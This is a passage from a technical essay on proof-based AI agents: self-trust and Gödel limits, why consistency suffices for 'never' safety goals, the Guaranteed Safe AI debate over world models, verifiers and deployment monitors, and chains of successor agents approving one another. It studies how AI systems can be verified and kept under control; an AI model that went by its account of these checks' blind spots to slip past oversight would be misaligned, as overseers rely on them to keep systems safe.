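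Willard acknowledges that his systems are awkward, and offers them as a partial explanation of how people can have an instinctive faith in their own consistency. The controller's loss is more practical, because in ISREF(A) it could not prove that every step of the world's history is followed by another. A system that keeps addition avoids this problem, but its guarantee covers only successors that use tableau proofs, which can be far longer than ordinary ones. Such a system also cannot prove that any two numbers have a product, which is a limitation because reasoning about codes of ever longer histories needs numbers that grow quickly.

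### "Assertible" instead of "true"

Weaver leaves arithmetic alone and changes what the agent concludes from a proof. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, he calls a sentence assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. He adds a predicate for this to a theory S, such as PA. Its main axioms are:

- If φ, then φ is assertible.
- If φ and "φ → ψ" are assertible, so is ψ.
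- If φ(n) is assertible for each number n, then "for every n, φ(n)" is assertible.

A final axiom states that all the other axioms of the enlarged system are assertible. The logic is intuitionistic, so the system does not assume "φ or not φ" for sentences about assertibility, though Weaver keeps it for ordinary arithmetic.

The system "verifies its own soundness" in the sense that it proves the single sentence "every theorem of this system is assertible". It shows that the axioms are assertible and that each rule of inference preserves assertibility, so the last line of any proof is assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible, but it does not prove that it is consistent.

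Weaver leaves out the step from "φ is assertible" to φ. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is assertible by the first axiom, which contradicts L. So the system refutes L and concludes that L is not not assertible. In intuitionistic logic, this does not imply that L is assertible, and no contradiction follows. If the system also had the implication "if L is assertible, then L", the refutation of L would show that L is not assertible. This is L itself, so the system would prove both L and its negation.

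To prove that the system is safe, Weaver assumes that S is sound and builds a collection of sentences to count as false. The collection starts with the false sentences of arithmetic. At each later stage, "φ is assertible" is added if φ was in the collection at the stage before. He then checks that no axiom is in the collection and that the rules never derive a sentence in it from premises outside it. The system therefore proves no false sentence of arithmetic, and does not prove that any such sentence is assertible.

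S must be sound here. If S is only consistent, the enlarged system is still consistent, because we can interpret every sentence as assertible. But if S is PA*, the enlarged system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

An agent can benefit from all this only if its designer changes the rule for acting. Under Weaver's "box rule", if φ permits an action, then "φ is assertible" permits it too. This isn't enough for an agent to approve a successor that also follows the box rule. The successor may have proved only that the goal is assertible, and the parent can then infer only that it is assertible that the goal is assertible. In the interview with MIRI, Weaver explains how to handle this. A parent that accepts nine layers of "it is assertible that" can build a successor that accepts eight, because the parent adds one layer when it infers that whatever the successor proves is assertible. The successor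 can build one that accepts seven, and so on.

This line ends after a few generations, like the tower of theories. To continue it forever, Weaver adds an infinite sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each exactly one larger than the next, and lets the ith agent accept κᵢ layers. The axioms for these constants are consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of them, and ordinary natural numbers can satisfy those. But no ordinary numbers satisfy them all, since a sequence of ordinary numbers cannot decrease forever. Weaver accepts that the solution is nonstandard and thinks this is probably unavoidable. He mentions a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that makes the point precise, and relates it to the procrastination paradox.

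*A Formal System for Reasoning About Assertibility, Truth, and Meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) presents a new system, ATM, which contains no arithmetic, only sentences about one another's assertibility, truth and meaningfulness. ATM includes the missing step as a rule, so once it has proved "φ is assertible", it may infer φ. It still excludes the implication "if φ is assertible, then φ", which would cover proofs that nobody has produced yet. Weaver considers even the rule circular if adopted everywhere, and uses it here mainly for convenience. He proves ATM consistent using another collection of false sentences built in stages.

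ATM gives up the ability to rule out that 0 = 1 is assertible. It even proves that 0 = 1 is not not assertible. Weaver admits that this sounds absurd to anyone who thinks in classical logic, and interprets it as an inability to exclude the possibility. An agent under the box rule therefore cannot show that its permissions are reliable. It acts because a good outcome is assertible, but the assurance that assertible outcomes happen comes from the designer's proof outside the system.

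### Consistency, case by case

Changing what counts as a proof can also let a theory prove its own consistency. Suppose a proof of φ counts only if the negation of φ has no proof of the same length or shorter. If PA is consistent, this changes none of its theorems, and PA can now prove that it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Whittle (2017), in *Proving Unprovability*, objects that this makes the question trivial. Even Gottlob Frege's inconsistent system for arithmetic becomes consistent under the new definition, whereas the question of interest is whether a theory is consistent under the ordinary one.

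The logician Sergei Artemov keeps the usual notion of proof but disputes that Con(PA) correctly states consistency. In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), he argues that PA is consistent if no particular derivation ends in 0 = 1, and that PA can prove this case by case. Con(PA) combines all the cases into one sentence about every number. But PA's axioms also hold in structures with extra, infinitely large "numbers", some of which may behave like codes of proofs although they code no actual derivation. On Artemov's view, Con(PA) is therefore stronger than consistency, and Gödel's theorem does not show that PA cannot prove its own consistency.

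Given any derivation in PA, PA can prove that none of its lines is 0 = 1 by proving that every line is true, rather than just inspecting the last line. A derivation is finite, so there is a limit to how many times "for every" and "there is" alternate in its formulas, and PA can define truth for formulas up to that limit. A single program can write out the appropriate PA proof for any derivation, and PA can prove that the program always succeeds.

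This may be a good answer to what consistency means, but a parent that wants to build a successor has to know, before the successor has found any proofs, that none of them will lead to a bad action. The parent therefore needs a single statement about all the successor's proofs, which a method for justifying each proof once it is available does not provide.

A designer cannot simply add a rule that combines the separate proofs into one. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* considers systems that prove "for every n, φ(n)" whenever they prove "for every n, φ(n) is provable". No consistent extension of PA has this property. Let φ(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in this system". The system can prove that φ(n) is provable for every n, because if n does not code such a proof, a calculation confirms it, and if n does, the system is inconsistent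 and proves everything. With the property, the system would then prove "for every n, φ(n)", which states its own consistency.

Using the truth definitions, PA can prove, for any fixed limit on quantifier alternations, a single sentence stating that all derivations within that limit have true conclusions. A parent that uses PA can therefore approve a successor that acts only on such derivations. But the successor cannot prove the same statement about its own limit without exceeding it, so it can approve only agents with a lower limit, and the sequence of successors must again end.

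## Are proof-based rules sound for conditions of the form "this never happens"?

A designer can restrict the goals for which the agent acts on proofs, instead of looking for a theory that trusts itself. If the goal is a universal condition, such as "the tank never overflows", the designer only has to assume that T is consistent, not that it is sound.

### The theorem and its proof

Let S be a universal condition, and let b be an action that a finite record of the world can confirm, such as "the controller starts program q at step 5".

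> If T is consistent, T ⊢ (b → S), and the agent does b, then S is true.

To prove this, suppose that the agent does b and S fails.

1. Some finite record shows the agent doing b. S is universal, so it fails at some particular moment, and a long enough record shows that moment too.
2. "b and not S" is therefore a true existential sentence. T proves every true sentence of this kind, so T proves "b and not S".
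3. T also proves b → S. Together with b, this gives S, so T proves both S and its negation.
4. T is therefore inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

Suppose the controller starts a valve program at step 5 and the tank overflows at step 40. The record of the first 40 steps contains both events, and T can verify it line by line. If T had also proved that starting the program keeps the tank safe, T would be inconsistent.

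The argument does not depend on what else T proves or on where the proof came from. It holds even if T proves false statements about other matters and a hostile suggester chose the action.

Consistency is also necessary because, as the University of Birmingham's *Hilbert's Programme* notes, an inconsistent theory proves false universal statements, such as "every number differs from itself". A theory of the kind considered here is therefore consistent if and only if all its universal theorems are true.

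The theorem may not apply if the description of the action includes a claim about every later step. Suppose a machine opens the inlet and shuts it only if it finds a proof of ⊥ in PA, and the controller uses PA*, which is PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. Let b be "the controller starts the machine, and the inlet then stays open at every later step". PA* proves that the machine will eventually shut the inlet, so it refutes b. It therefore proves b → S for every S, including "the tank never overflows". In reality the inlet stays open and the tank overflows. The proof of the theorem fails at line 1, because no finite record can confirm that the inlet stays open forever. If b is just "the controller starts the machine at step 5", the theorem applies.

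### One false axiom, two goals

PA* is consistent, so all its universal theorems are true. But it proves that a search through 0, 1, 2 and so on for the code of a proof of ⊥ in PA will succeed, though the search will go on forever. Suppose someone offers three machines to a controller that uses PA*, and each machine carries out this search.

| What the machine does | What PA* proves about it | What would really happen | The controller's decision |
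|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the button when the search succeeds | The button goes down eventually | The button stays up | Starts the machine for the button goal, which then fails |
| Keeps the inlet shut, but floods the tank when the search succeeds | The tank overflows | The tank never overflows | Refuses a safe machine |
| Opens the inlet, and shuts it when the search succeeds | The tank overflows at step 100 | The tank overflows at step 100 | Refuses a dangerous machine |

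The false axiom can make the controller too pessimistic about the tank, but never too optimistic. This holds even for the third machine, where PA* proves that the inlet will shut, because the axiom doesn't specify when the search succeeds. To prove that the tank is safe, PA* would have to prove that the search succeeds before the water reaches the rim, and a calculation of the first 100 steps shows that it doesn't.

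The two goals also differ in the evidence a designer can have for trusting T. If T were inconsistent, a finite proof would show it, so a long and thorough search that finds no contradiction is some reason to trust T about the tank. The same search is no reason to trust T about the button, because it would find no contradiction in PA* either.

### Hilbert's programme

The theorem is much older than proof-based agents. In the 1920s, David Hilbert wanted to defend classical mathematics against critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer, who objected to reasoning about infinite totalities as if they were given. Hilbert proposed to write mathematics as formal systems and prove those systems consistent by "finitary" methods, which use only elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols. He distinguished "real" statements, which a calculation can verify, from "ideal" ones. He compared ideal statements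 to the imaginary numbers because both simplify and complete a theory.

Hermann Weyl asked why the consistency of such a system should be a reason to believe the mathematics in it. Hilbert gave an answer for universal statements in a 1928 paper, as Zach explains in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*. Suppose that the system proves A(x), where x stands for any number, but that A(7) is false. A(7) can be checked by calculation, so the system proves its negation. Substituting 7 for x in the proof of A(x) also gives a proof of A(7), so the system is inconsistent. Therefore, if the system is consistent, A holds for every number. This is the theorem about the tank without the action b.

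Historians disagree about how central this was to Hilbert's aims. According to Zach, Georg Kreisel, who had given the first reply to Henkin's question, was the most influential advocate of this reading of the programme. In 1951, Kreisel cited results by Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays, which use the procedure from a particular consistency proof to turn a proof of A(x) into a calculation that verifies any given case, such as A(7). From 1960, Kreisel instead cited the 1928 argument, which works with any finitary consistency proof. Zach replies that Hilbert never clearly stated this aim and that Hilbert's real statements contained no variables. The University of Birmingham account, however, counts universal statements as real.

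The argument lets an agent use mathematics that its designer does not believe. The controller may reason about infinite sets in ZFC to prove that the tank never overflows, even if the designer does not think such sets exist. The same is true of the large cardinals that Fallenstein and Kumar had to assume. The conclusion about the tank holds as long as assuming them leads to no contradiction.

Hilbert wanted to prove consistency rather than assume it. In the University of Birmingham account, finitary mathematics would prove the consistency of a first abstract theory, which would prove the consistency of a stronger one, and so on. Consistency is a universal condition, so any proof of it in a consistent theory is correct. Confidence in finitary mathematics would then have extended to every theory in the hierarchy. Gödel's second theorem rules this out, because finitary mathematics cannot prove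 even its own consistency, let alone that of a stronger theory.

Later consistency proofs therefore use assumptions from outside the theory. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent by defining steps that simplify any proof in PA. He gave each proof an ordinal below ε₀, the limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, and showed that the ordinal falls at every step. A descending sequence of ordinals must end, so the simplification must end too, in a proof too simple to derive a contradiction. PA cannot prove that all these sequences end, but a designer who accepts that they do can rely on PA's proofs about the tank without any general notion of arithmetical truth.

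### When every request must get an answer

Many goals require something to happen as well as something not to happen. For example, "every request eventually gets an answer" means that each request is followed, at some later step, by its answer. A consistent theory can prove that a goal of this form is met when it isn't. Suppose a server holds all requests until it finds a proof of ⊥ in PA. PA* proves that every request gets an answer, but none ever does.

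If the goal is "every request eventually gets an answer", the designer must assume that T's existential theorems are true. Suppose that T proves that b implies the goal, and that the agent does b, but request 17 never gets an answer. T proves b, because b is a true existential sentence, so T proves that request 17 gets an answer. This is a false existential theorem, which the assumption rules out.

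Łełyk and Walsh give the general pattern in terms of 1-consistency. A theory T is 1-consistent if it is compatible with every true universal sentence or, equivalently, if every existential sentence it proves is true. If T proves a false existential sentence, it contradicts that sentence's negation, which is a true universal sentence, and the argument also works in reverse. PA* is consistent but not 1-consistent, because it contradicts the true universal sentence Con(PA). 2-consistency is the stronger version for sentences of the form "for every x there is a y".

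| Condition | Logical form | Sufficient assumption about T |
|---|---|---|
| The tank never overflows | For every | Consistency |
| The button goes down eventually | There is | 1-consistency |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | For every, there is | 1-consistency |
| From some step on, the water level never changes | There is, for every | 2-consistency |

The request goal needs no stronger assumption than the button goal, although it promises infinitely many things.

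A condition can contain the word "never" without being universal. "The pump never breaks down for good" means that the pump restarts after every breakdown, so it has the same form as the request goal. Conversely, a deadline can turn a requirement that something eventually happens into a universal condition. If every request must get an answer within ten steps, any failure shows up at a particular moment, and consistency suffices again. Computer scientists who verify programs make a similar distinction between safety properties ("nothing bad happens") and liveness properties ("something good eventually happens").

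### What the agent can prove for itself

The designer establishes the theorem by reasoning about T from outside. The agent can carry out nearly all of this reasoning in T. Let φ be any universal sentence, and suppose, reasoning in T, that φ is provable but false:

1. The negation of φ is then a true existential sentence.
2. T proves σ → □σ for every existential σ, so the negation of φ is also provable.
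3. Both φ and its negation are provable, so □⊥ holds.
4. This contradicts Con(T).

T therefore proves "if Con(T), then □φ → φ" for every universal φ. Conversely, ⊥ counts as a universal sentence, and its reflection principle is Con(T). So T proves the reflection principles for all universal sentences if and only if it proves Con(T), which it cannot do if it is consistent.

Towsner and Walsh (2025), in *A classification of incompleteness statements*, restate Gödel's second theorem as a result about universal theorems. If a sufficiently strong theory has axioms that a computer can list, and all its universal theorems are true, then the theory cannot prove that all its universal theorems are true. They also consider eight variants of this result for stronger kinds of soundness, in a language that also describes sets of numbers, and find that only two hold.

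Some of the counterexamples take a sound theory U and define a new theory that has U's axioms if U is sound in the relevant sense, and no axioms otherwise. The new theory is sound in either case, and it can prove this about itself. Since U is in fact sound, the new theory has the same axioms as U. An agent can't use this construction, because its checker would have to determine whether U is sound before accepting any axiom.

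Restricting the goal therefore reduces what the designer must assume, but the agent still cannot prove the assumption. The parent with the two registers had the same problem.

Restricting goals to universal statements simplifies the missing assumption. T+1 adds a reflection principle for every formula to handle arbitrary goals, but the single axiom Con(T) is enough for universal ones. A parent that uses T together with Con(T) can therefore approve a successor that uses T. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* applies this argument to goals of the form b → G to study endless lines of successors. Such a goal is universal if G is universal and a bounded calculation can check whether b happens.

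The controller faces the same difficulty even if it never builds a successor. "The tank never overflows" covers all later steps, so a proof of b → S must also cover what the controller does after b. If the controller will keep acting on proofs in T it has not yet seen, it may need Con(T) to show those actions are safe.

### Safe actions without proofs

If T is consistent, the controller never accepts a dangerous action, but it may refuse a safe one. For example, it refuses the valve program that searches for a contradiction in T and floods the tank if it finds one. Adding Con(T) as an axiom lets the controller approve this program, but it must then refuse a similar program that searches for a contradiction in the stronger theory. Each further consistency axiom creates another case of the same kind.

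Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues more generally, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that a system cannot be both fully general and reliably certifiable. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Any formal framework that contains PA also cannot prove that some safe systems are safe. A verifier must then either miss some safe systems or issue false certificates.

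When a condition says that something never happens, a proof checker with a consistent theory issues no false certificates, but it will fail to certify some safe systems. The impossibility results apply to a verifier that has to give the right verdict on every system, whereas a designer usually needs only one useful system with a proof of safety.

### The model and the world

The theorem also assumes that T describes the world correctly. This is easy to ensure for the controller's computable world but not for a physical tank. Suppose T has an axiom that the inlet lets in at most 3 litres per step, while the real inlet lets in 4. This false axiom need not contradict anything else in T, and T may then prove that a filling schedule is safe even though it will flood the room. The proof of the theorem relied on T being able to recalculate any overflow, but here T calculates what happens in a tank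 with a slower inlet.

This gap is central to the debate about *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes systems with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the AI meets the specification relative to the model. The certificate may be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The AI can remain a black box, like the suggester in Fallenstein and Soares's design. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) described formal verification as providing a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but judged that existing methods could not yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems.

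If the specification is a universal condition and the verifier checks formal proofs, the logic adds very little risk, because it only has to be consistent. The main risks are that the specification leaves out something important or that the model is wrong.

A specification has the right form only if a computer can check for the bad event. Fallenstein gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of a universal goal, if a bounded calculation can check whether the world still exists at time t. Writing such a check for the real world would be most of the work. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A designer could substitute a simpler measure, but one that tracks harm in ordinary situations may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against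 it.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, gives a more tractable example in a comment under Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A DNA synthesis machine could refuse any sequence not on a list approved by a biosafety board. The condition that it never makes an unlisted sequence is a universal condition about the machine, whereas a condition that nothing it makes ever harms anyone would require a model of human biology. The simpler specification is useful only if the board has chosen the list well, which no proof about the machine can establish.

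Critics of the proposal focus on the world model. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches reality closely enough. He would rather put the effort into asking directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points to the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain failures inside the software, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. In an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of that risk.

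Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. A model can also include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1%, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000, and it approaches zero as n grows. So if ε is constant, the bound gives no assurance for "never", however small ε is. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system could run for a limited period and then shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

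Another reply is that a model can be safe without being exact. Ammann, also a co-author of the proposal, recommends models that deliberately allow for more than can really happen. If T's upper limit for the inlet is 5 litres per step, that limit holds for the real inlet, which lets in 4, and what T proves from it also holds for the real tank. However, the controller must then refuse some filling schedules that the tank could handle. Ammann accepts a similar drawback in biology, where a cautious test for viruses that might enter human cells would also exclude some helpful gene therapies.

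Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that he doesn't believe anyone can build useful models of this kind for non-trivial safety properties. For a tank inlet, an engineer can measure the flow and add a margin. Nobody knows how to set a comparable bound on how people respond to a persuasive chatbot, and Ammann agrees that chatbots are a poor fit for the approach. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many important tasks resemble the tank. Better automated provers would not resolve this disagreement, because they make proofs easier to find but don't make the model more accurate.

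Hatfield-Dodds thought the plan to monitor systems after deployment was excellent, but objected that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The objection is fair if the result is called a guarantee without qualification. But the proof covers only the model, and a monitor can test whether the model is right. If a flow meter shows 6 litres in one step, the 5-litre axiom is false, and the controller can shut the inlet before the tank is full. This works only if the error shows up early enough and shutting the inlet still helps.

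### A safe default

The theorem covers only what happens after the agent acts on a proof, so the designer must show separately that the default outcome is safe when the agent finds none. The controller's inlet starts shut, so refusing every proposal keeps the tank from overflowing. If the inlet had started open, the same refusals would flood the tank. Dalrymple and colleagues give a self-driving car as an example where doing nothing is unsafe, because its controller cannot simply switch off while the car is moving. They recommend a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state.

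A good backup can also remove the agent's need to trust its own later proofs. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller may act only while a simpler baseline controller could still recover from the result. For the tank, the baseline could be to shut the inlet and keep it shut. The advanced controller then takes an action only if T proves that the tank would never overflow with the baseline taking over immediately afterwards.

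This is a universal condition about a simulated future, so if T is consistent, the condition is true after every action the controller takes. If it also holds at the start, the tank never overflows, because at every step the baseline could keep it safe from then on. The controller never has to prove anything about what it will prove later. But it must refuse some plans that would work, such as starting an inflow that the baseline cannot stop and then opening a drain before the tank is full.

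## Can an endless line of successors keep such a safety guarantee?

With a simple backup controller, the agent does not have to trust its own later proofs, but it must refuse some plans that would work. Alternatively, the parent can prove that its successor's theory is consistent. A parent that uses T together with Con(T) can do this for a successor that uses T. That successor lacks the axiom Con(T), however, so it cannot approve another successor that uses T. Starting with more consistency axioms allows a longer line of successors, but not an endless one.

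Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found a way to continue the line forever at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. In the chain of theories that Fallenstein describes, each theory Tₙ consists of PA and one further axiom:

> If n does not code a proof of ⊥ in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The condition comes from Herreshoff's chain, in which each theory has every reflection principle for the next. If ZFC is consistent, each theory can confirm its own condition by calculation, as in Herreshoff's chain, so every Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁).

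Without this condition, every theory in the chain would be inconsistent, by the same uniqueness result that Stiennon uses against the naive chain.

### Why the theories are sound

The consistency proof follows the one for Herreshoff's chain. It starts inside ZFC:

1. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let N be the smallest number that codes a proof of ⊥ in ZFC.
2. The condition fails at N, and PA can verify this, so T_N proves only what PA proves. The theory before it is then equivalent to PA + Con(PA), the one before that to PA plus the consistency of PA + Con(PA), and so on back to T₀.
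3. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, so T₀ is consistent.

ZFC therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent. As with Herreshoff's chain, it follows that T₀ and all the later theories are consistent, provided ZFC is.

The only axiom Tₙ adds to PA is that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if a certain condition holds. Since Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, this axiom is true, so Tₙ is sound.

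Herreshoff's theories, by contrast, all prove the false sentence "ZF is inconsistent". The proof requires each theory to trust the next about this sentence, which is existential. Christiano and Fallenstein's theories trust each other only about universal sentences, so the same proof does not work in them.

Fallenstein adds that the condition could refer to contradictions in T₀ instead of ZFC. PA then proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, it is equivalent to one of the theories PA, PA + Con(PA) and so on, where each theory after PA adds the statement that the previous one is consistent. A designer who believes all of these theories are consistent can use the chain without relying on set theory.

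### Three generations of the tank controller

Consistency is enough for the tank because its goal is a universal statement. Since Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), it also proves that every universal theorem of Tₙ₊₁ is true.

Let S be the sentence "the tank never overflows". The first controller uses T₀ and takes an action b only after finding a proof of b → S. At step 10 it considers installing a second controller on a faster computer. The second controller follows the same rule but uses T₁, and it leaves the inlet shut until it finds a proof. The first controller can reason in T₀ as follows:

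1. The inlet stays shut until the second controller acts, so the tank cannot overflow before then.
2. If the second controller never acts, the inlet stays shut forever and S holds.
3. If it does act, it takes some action b for which T₁ proves b → S. A bounded calculation can check whether b happens, so b → S is a universal condition. It is therefore true, and since b happens, S holds.

T₀ thus proves that installing the second controller at step 10 keeps the tank safe, and the first controller goes ahead.

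At step 500 the second controller wants to hand over to a third, which will use T₂. It repeats the argument with every index raised by one. The only new check is that 1, rather than 0, does not code a contradiction in ZFC. The third controller then finds a valve program that opens the inlet only while the water is at least 5 litres below the rim. The inlet lets in at most 3 litres per step, so T₂ proves by induction that the tank never overflows, and the third controller starts the program at step 900.

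The first controller never considered the third controller or the valve program. Its proof covers them anyway, because S concerns all later steps, and the second controller could install the third only with a proof of S. A fourth controller can follow, then a fifth, and only the number n changes in their code. An agent whose goal is "do not destroy the world" could approve successors in the same way, provided the goal is written as a universal condition.

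Each theory in the chain is slightly weaker than the one before. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, because the extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁ is universal and Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein shows that this loss of strength is limited when measured by a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal, which for PA is Gentzen's ε₀. The ordinals along the chain never rise, and no sequence of ordinals falls forever, so from some generation onwards they are all the same. He conjectured that every theory in the chain has the same ordinal as PA.

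None of these theories proves Goodstein's theorem, because adding a true universal sentence to PA is never enough to prove it. A designer who wants more capable agents could replace PA with ZFC throughout and let the condition refer to contradictions in a theory stronger than ZFC.

### Discounted utility as a universal condition

Many agents have a goal that they can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Fallenstein and Soares show that their suggester-verifier agent can still use the chain if utility arrives step by step and later steps count for less. Let u(a, t) be the expected utility at step t if the agent takes action a now, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on be discount factors with a finite sum. To take action a instead of the fallback f, the agent needs a proof that

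> Σ γₜ u(a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ u(f, t),

where both sums run over all future steps. This does not look like a universal condition, since no finite calculation can add up infinitely many terms. Fallenstein and Soares therefore replace it with an equivalent statement:

> For all M and N: (Σ of γₜ u(a, t) up to step M) + (Σ of γₜ after step M) ≥ (Σ of γₜ u(f, t) up to step N).

The left side is the action's total score up to step M, plus the maximum score for every later step. The right side is only the fallback's total score up to step N. As M grows, the left side falls towards a's true total, and as N grows, the right side rises towards f's true total. If a is worse than f, even slightly, the inequality fails for some M and N.

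For example, let the discount factors be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. Suppose the fallback earns 1 at step 0 and nothing afterwards, for a total of 1. The action earns nothing at step 0 and 1 at every later step except step 10, for a total of 1 − 1/1024. Up to M = 9, the left side equals 1 and the inequality holds. At M = 10, the left side drops to 1 − 1/1024 and the inequality fails.

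The method requires the utilities and discount factors to be rational numbers that a program can compute, with a known rational sum. The sum after step M is then the total minus finitely many terms, so a finite calculation can check each pair of M and N. An agent that uses Tₙ can prove that if its successor proves the first inequality in Tₙ₊₁, the inequality is true. Fallenstein and Soares leave out the remaining details, but state that the agent can then justify an indefinite sequence of rewrites. Their agent that started from T₇ in the tower of theories had only seven rewrites.

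Discounting also prevents procrastination. If pressing the button earns 1 at the step when it is pressed, then with these discount factors pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 1/2. The agent can calculate this, so it presses the button. But it now wants the button pressed soon, whereas under the original goal the timing didn't matter.

### Every step, but not all steps at once

For any particular n, PA can prove that Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), but it cannot prove that this holds for every n. The obvious proof would have to show that no number codes a contradiction in ZFC. That statement is Con(ZFC), which PA does not prove.

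A cleverer choice of chain would not help, as logicians had known for decades. Haim Gaifman had asked whether a program can list an endless chain of consistent theories in which each proves the consistency of the next. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay each found the answer, which Łełyk and Walsh trace to books including one by Smoryński from 1985. It has two parts:

- A program can list such a chain, and its theories can all be sound extensions of PA.
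- PA never proves, as one general statement about such a chain, that every theory in it proves the next consistent.

Logicians already knew that chains like this exist, and Christiano and Fallenstein's contribution was to apply one to agents. Fallenstein does not mention the older theorem in his note, though he states its second part for his own chain in a footnote.

The argument against the naive chain also proves this second part. It shows that if PA proves the general statement for a chain, every theory in that chain is inconsistent.

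Each parent therefore has to establish its trust in the next theory for itself, by checking its own number n. This does not weaken the safety guarantee, because the first controller's proof that the tank never overflows does not assume that any later controller will approve a successor. A controller that failed to approve one would leave the inlet shut or keep doing what it had already proved safe. PA cannot prove in general that the line will continue, but a designer who accepts that ZFC is consistent can see that it will.

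The theories in these chains are also rather artificial. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, observes that all known endless chains depend on self-reference or similar tricks. Natural theories, the ones mathematicians use, seem to contain no endless descent in consistency strength, although nobody has defined "natural" precisely enough to prove this. An agent doesn't need natural axioms, only true ones, so the artificiality matters little here.

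### Goals that need more trust

A parent with the goal "every request eventually gets an answer" must know that its successor's theory is 1-consistent, meaning that all the theory's theorems of the form "for every x there is a y" are true. In a 2-consistent theory, theorems of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z" are also true. Each higher level of consistency covers theorems with one more change of quantifier.

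In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) determined how far up this hierarchy an endless computable chain can go. Their theorems are not about agents, so the match between levels and goals in this table is inferred from the theorems.

| What each parent proves about the next theory | Example of a goal this covers | Can a program list an endless chain of such theories? |
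|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | The tank never overflows | Yes |
| It is 1-consistent | Every request eventually gets an answer | Yes |
| It is 2-consistent | The water level eventually stops changing | No |

In Pakhomov and Walsh's chain for 1-consistency, each theory asserts that a certain fragment of PA proves a false existential sentence, by a proof with some code p. The nth theory also asserts that 1-consistency holds through p − n levels of a tower above a weak arithmetic. The next theory asserts this for one level fewer, so the nth theory can prove the next one 1-consistent. The fragment of PA is in fact sound, so no ordinary number is the code p, and the number of levels never reaches zero. The false assertion has the form "there is a p such that for every y", which is too complex to produce false theorems about requests.

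Łełyk and Walsh's construction is closer to Christiano and Fallenstein's and avoids the falsehood. Tₙ consists of a sound theory such as PA and, on one condition, the axiom "Tₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent". The condition is that every existential sentence that a certain stronger theory proves, by a proof with a code up to n, is true. A program can confirm this by searching for a witness to each sentence.

An agent in such a line can also pursue the button goal without falling into the procrastination paradox. Suppose each agent waits only if it has a valid proof in its own theory that the button will go down, and otherwise presses it. If some agent waits, its theory proves the existential sentence that the button will go down, and this sentence is true because the theory is 1-consistent. If no agent waits, the first one presses. In Herreshoff's chain, where the theories are not 1-consistent, every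 agent could wait. An agent that finds no proof still has to press the button or answer the request itself.

### Why the method stops at 2-consistency

Let D be the sentence "some program lists an endless chain of theories that contain PA, in which the first is 2-consistent and each proves that the next is". Pakhomov and Walsh show that D is false by reasoning in a theory that assumes it. With PA as the base theory, the argument runs:

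1. Take such a chain and remove its first theory, T₀. In the chain that remains, each theory still proves that the next is 2-consistent. This true statement has the form "for every n there is a proof".
2. T₀ is 2-consistent, so adding this statement to it produces no contradiction.
3. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. With the statement added, it therefore proves that the shortened chain is of the kind D describes, and so it proves D.
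4. A consistent theory that contains PA thus proves D, so PA with D is consistent.

PA with D now proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, and PA refutes D. The argument fails for 1-consistency at line 2, because a 1-consistent theory can be incompatible with a true statement of the form "for every n there is a proof".

This limits what a parent can guarantee about a goal such as "the water level eventually stops changing". For any sentence of the form "there is an x such that for every y, x and y pass a check", a machine can test x = 0 against y = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Whenever the check fails, the machine changes the water level and moves on to the next x. The level eventually stops changing if and only if the sentence is true.

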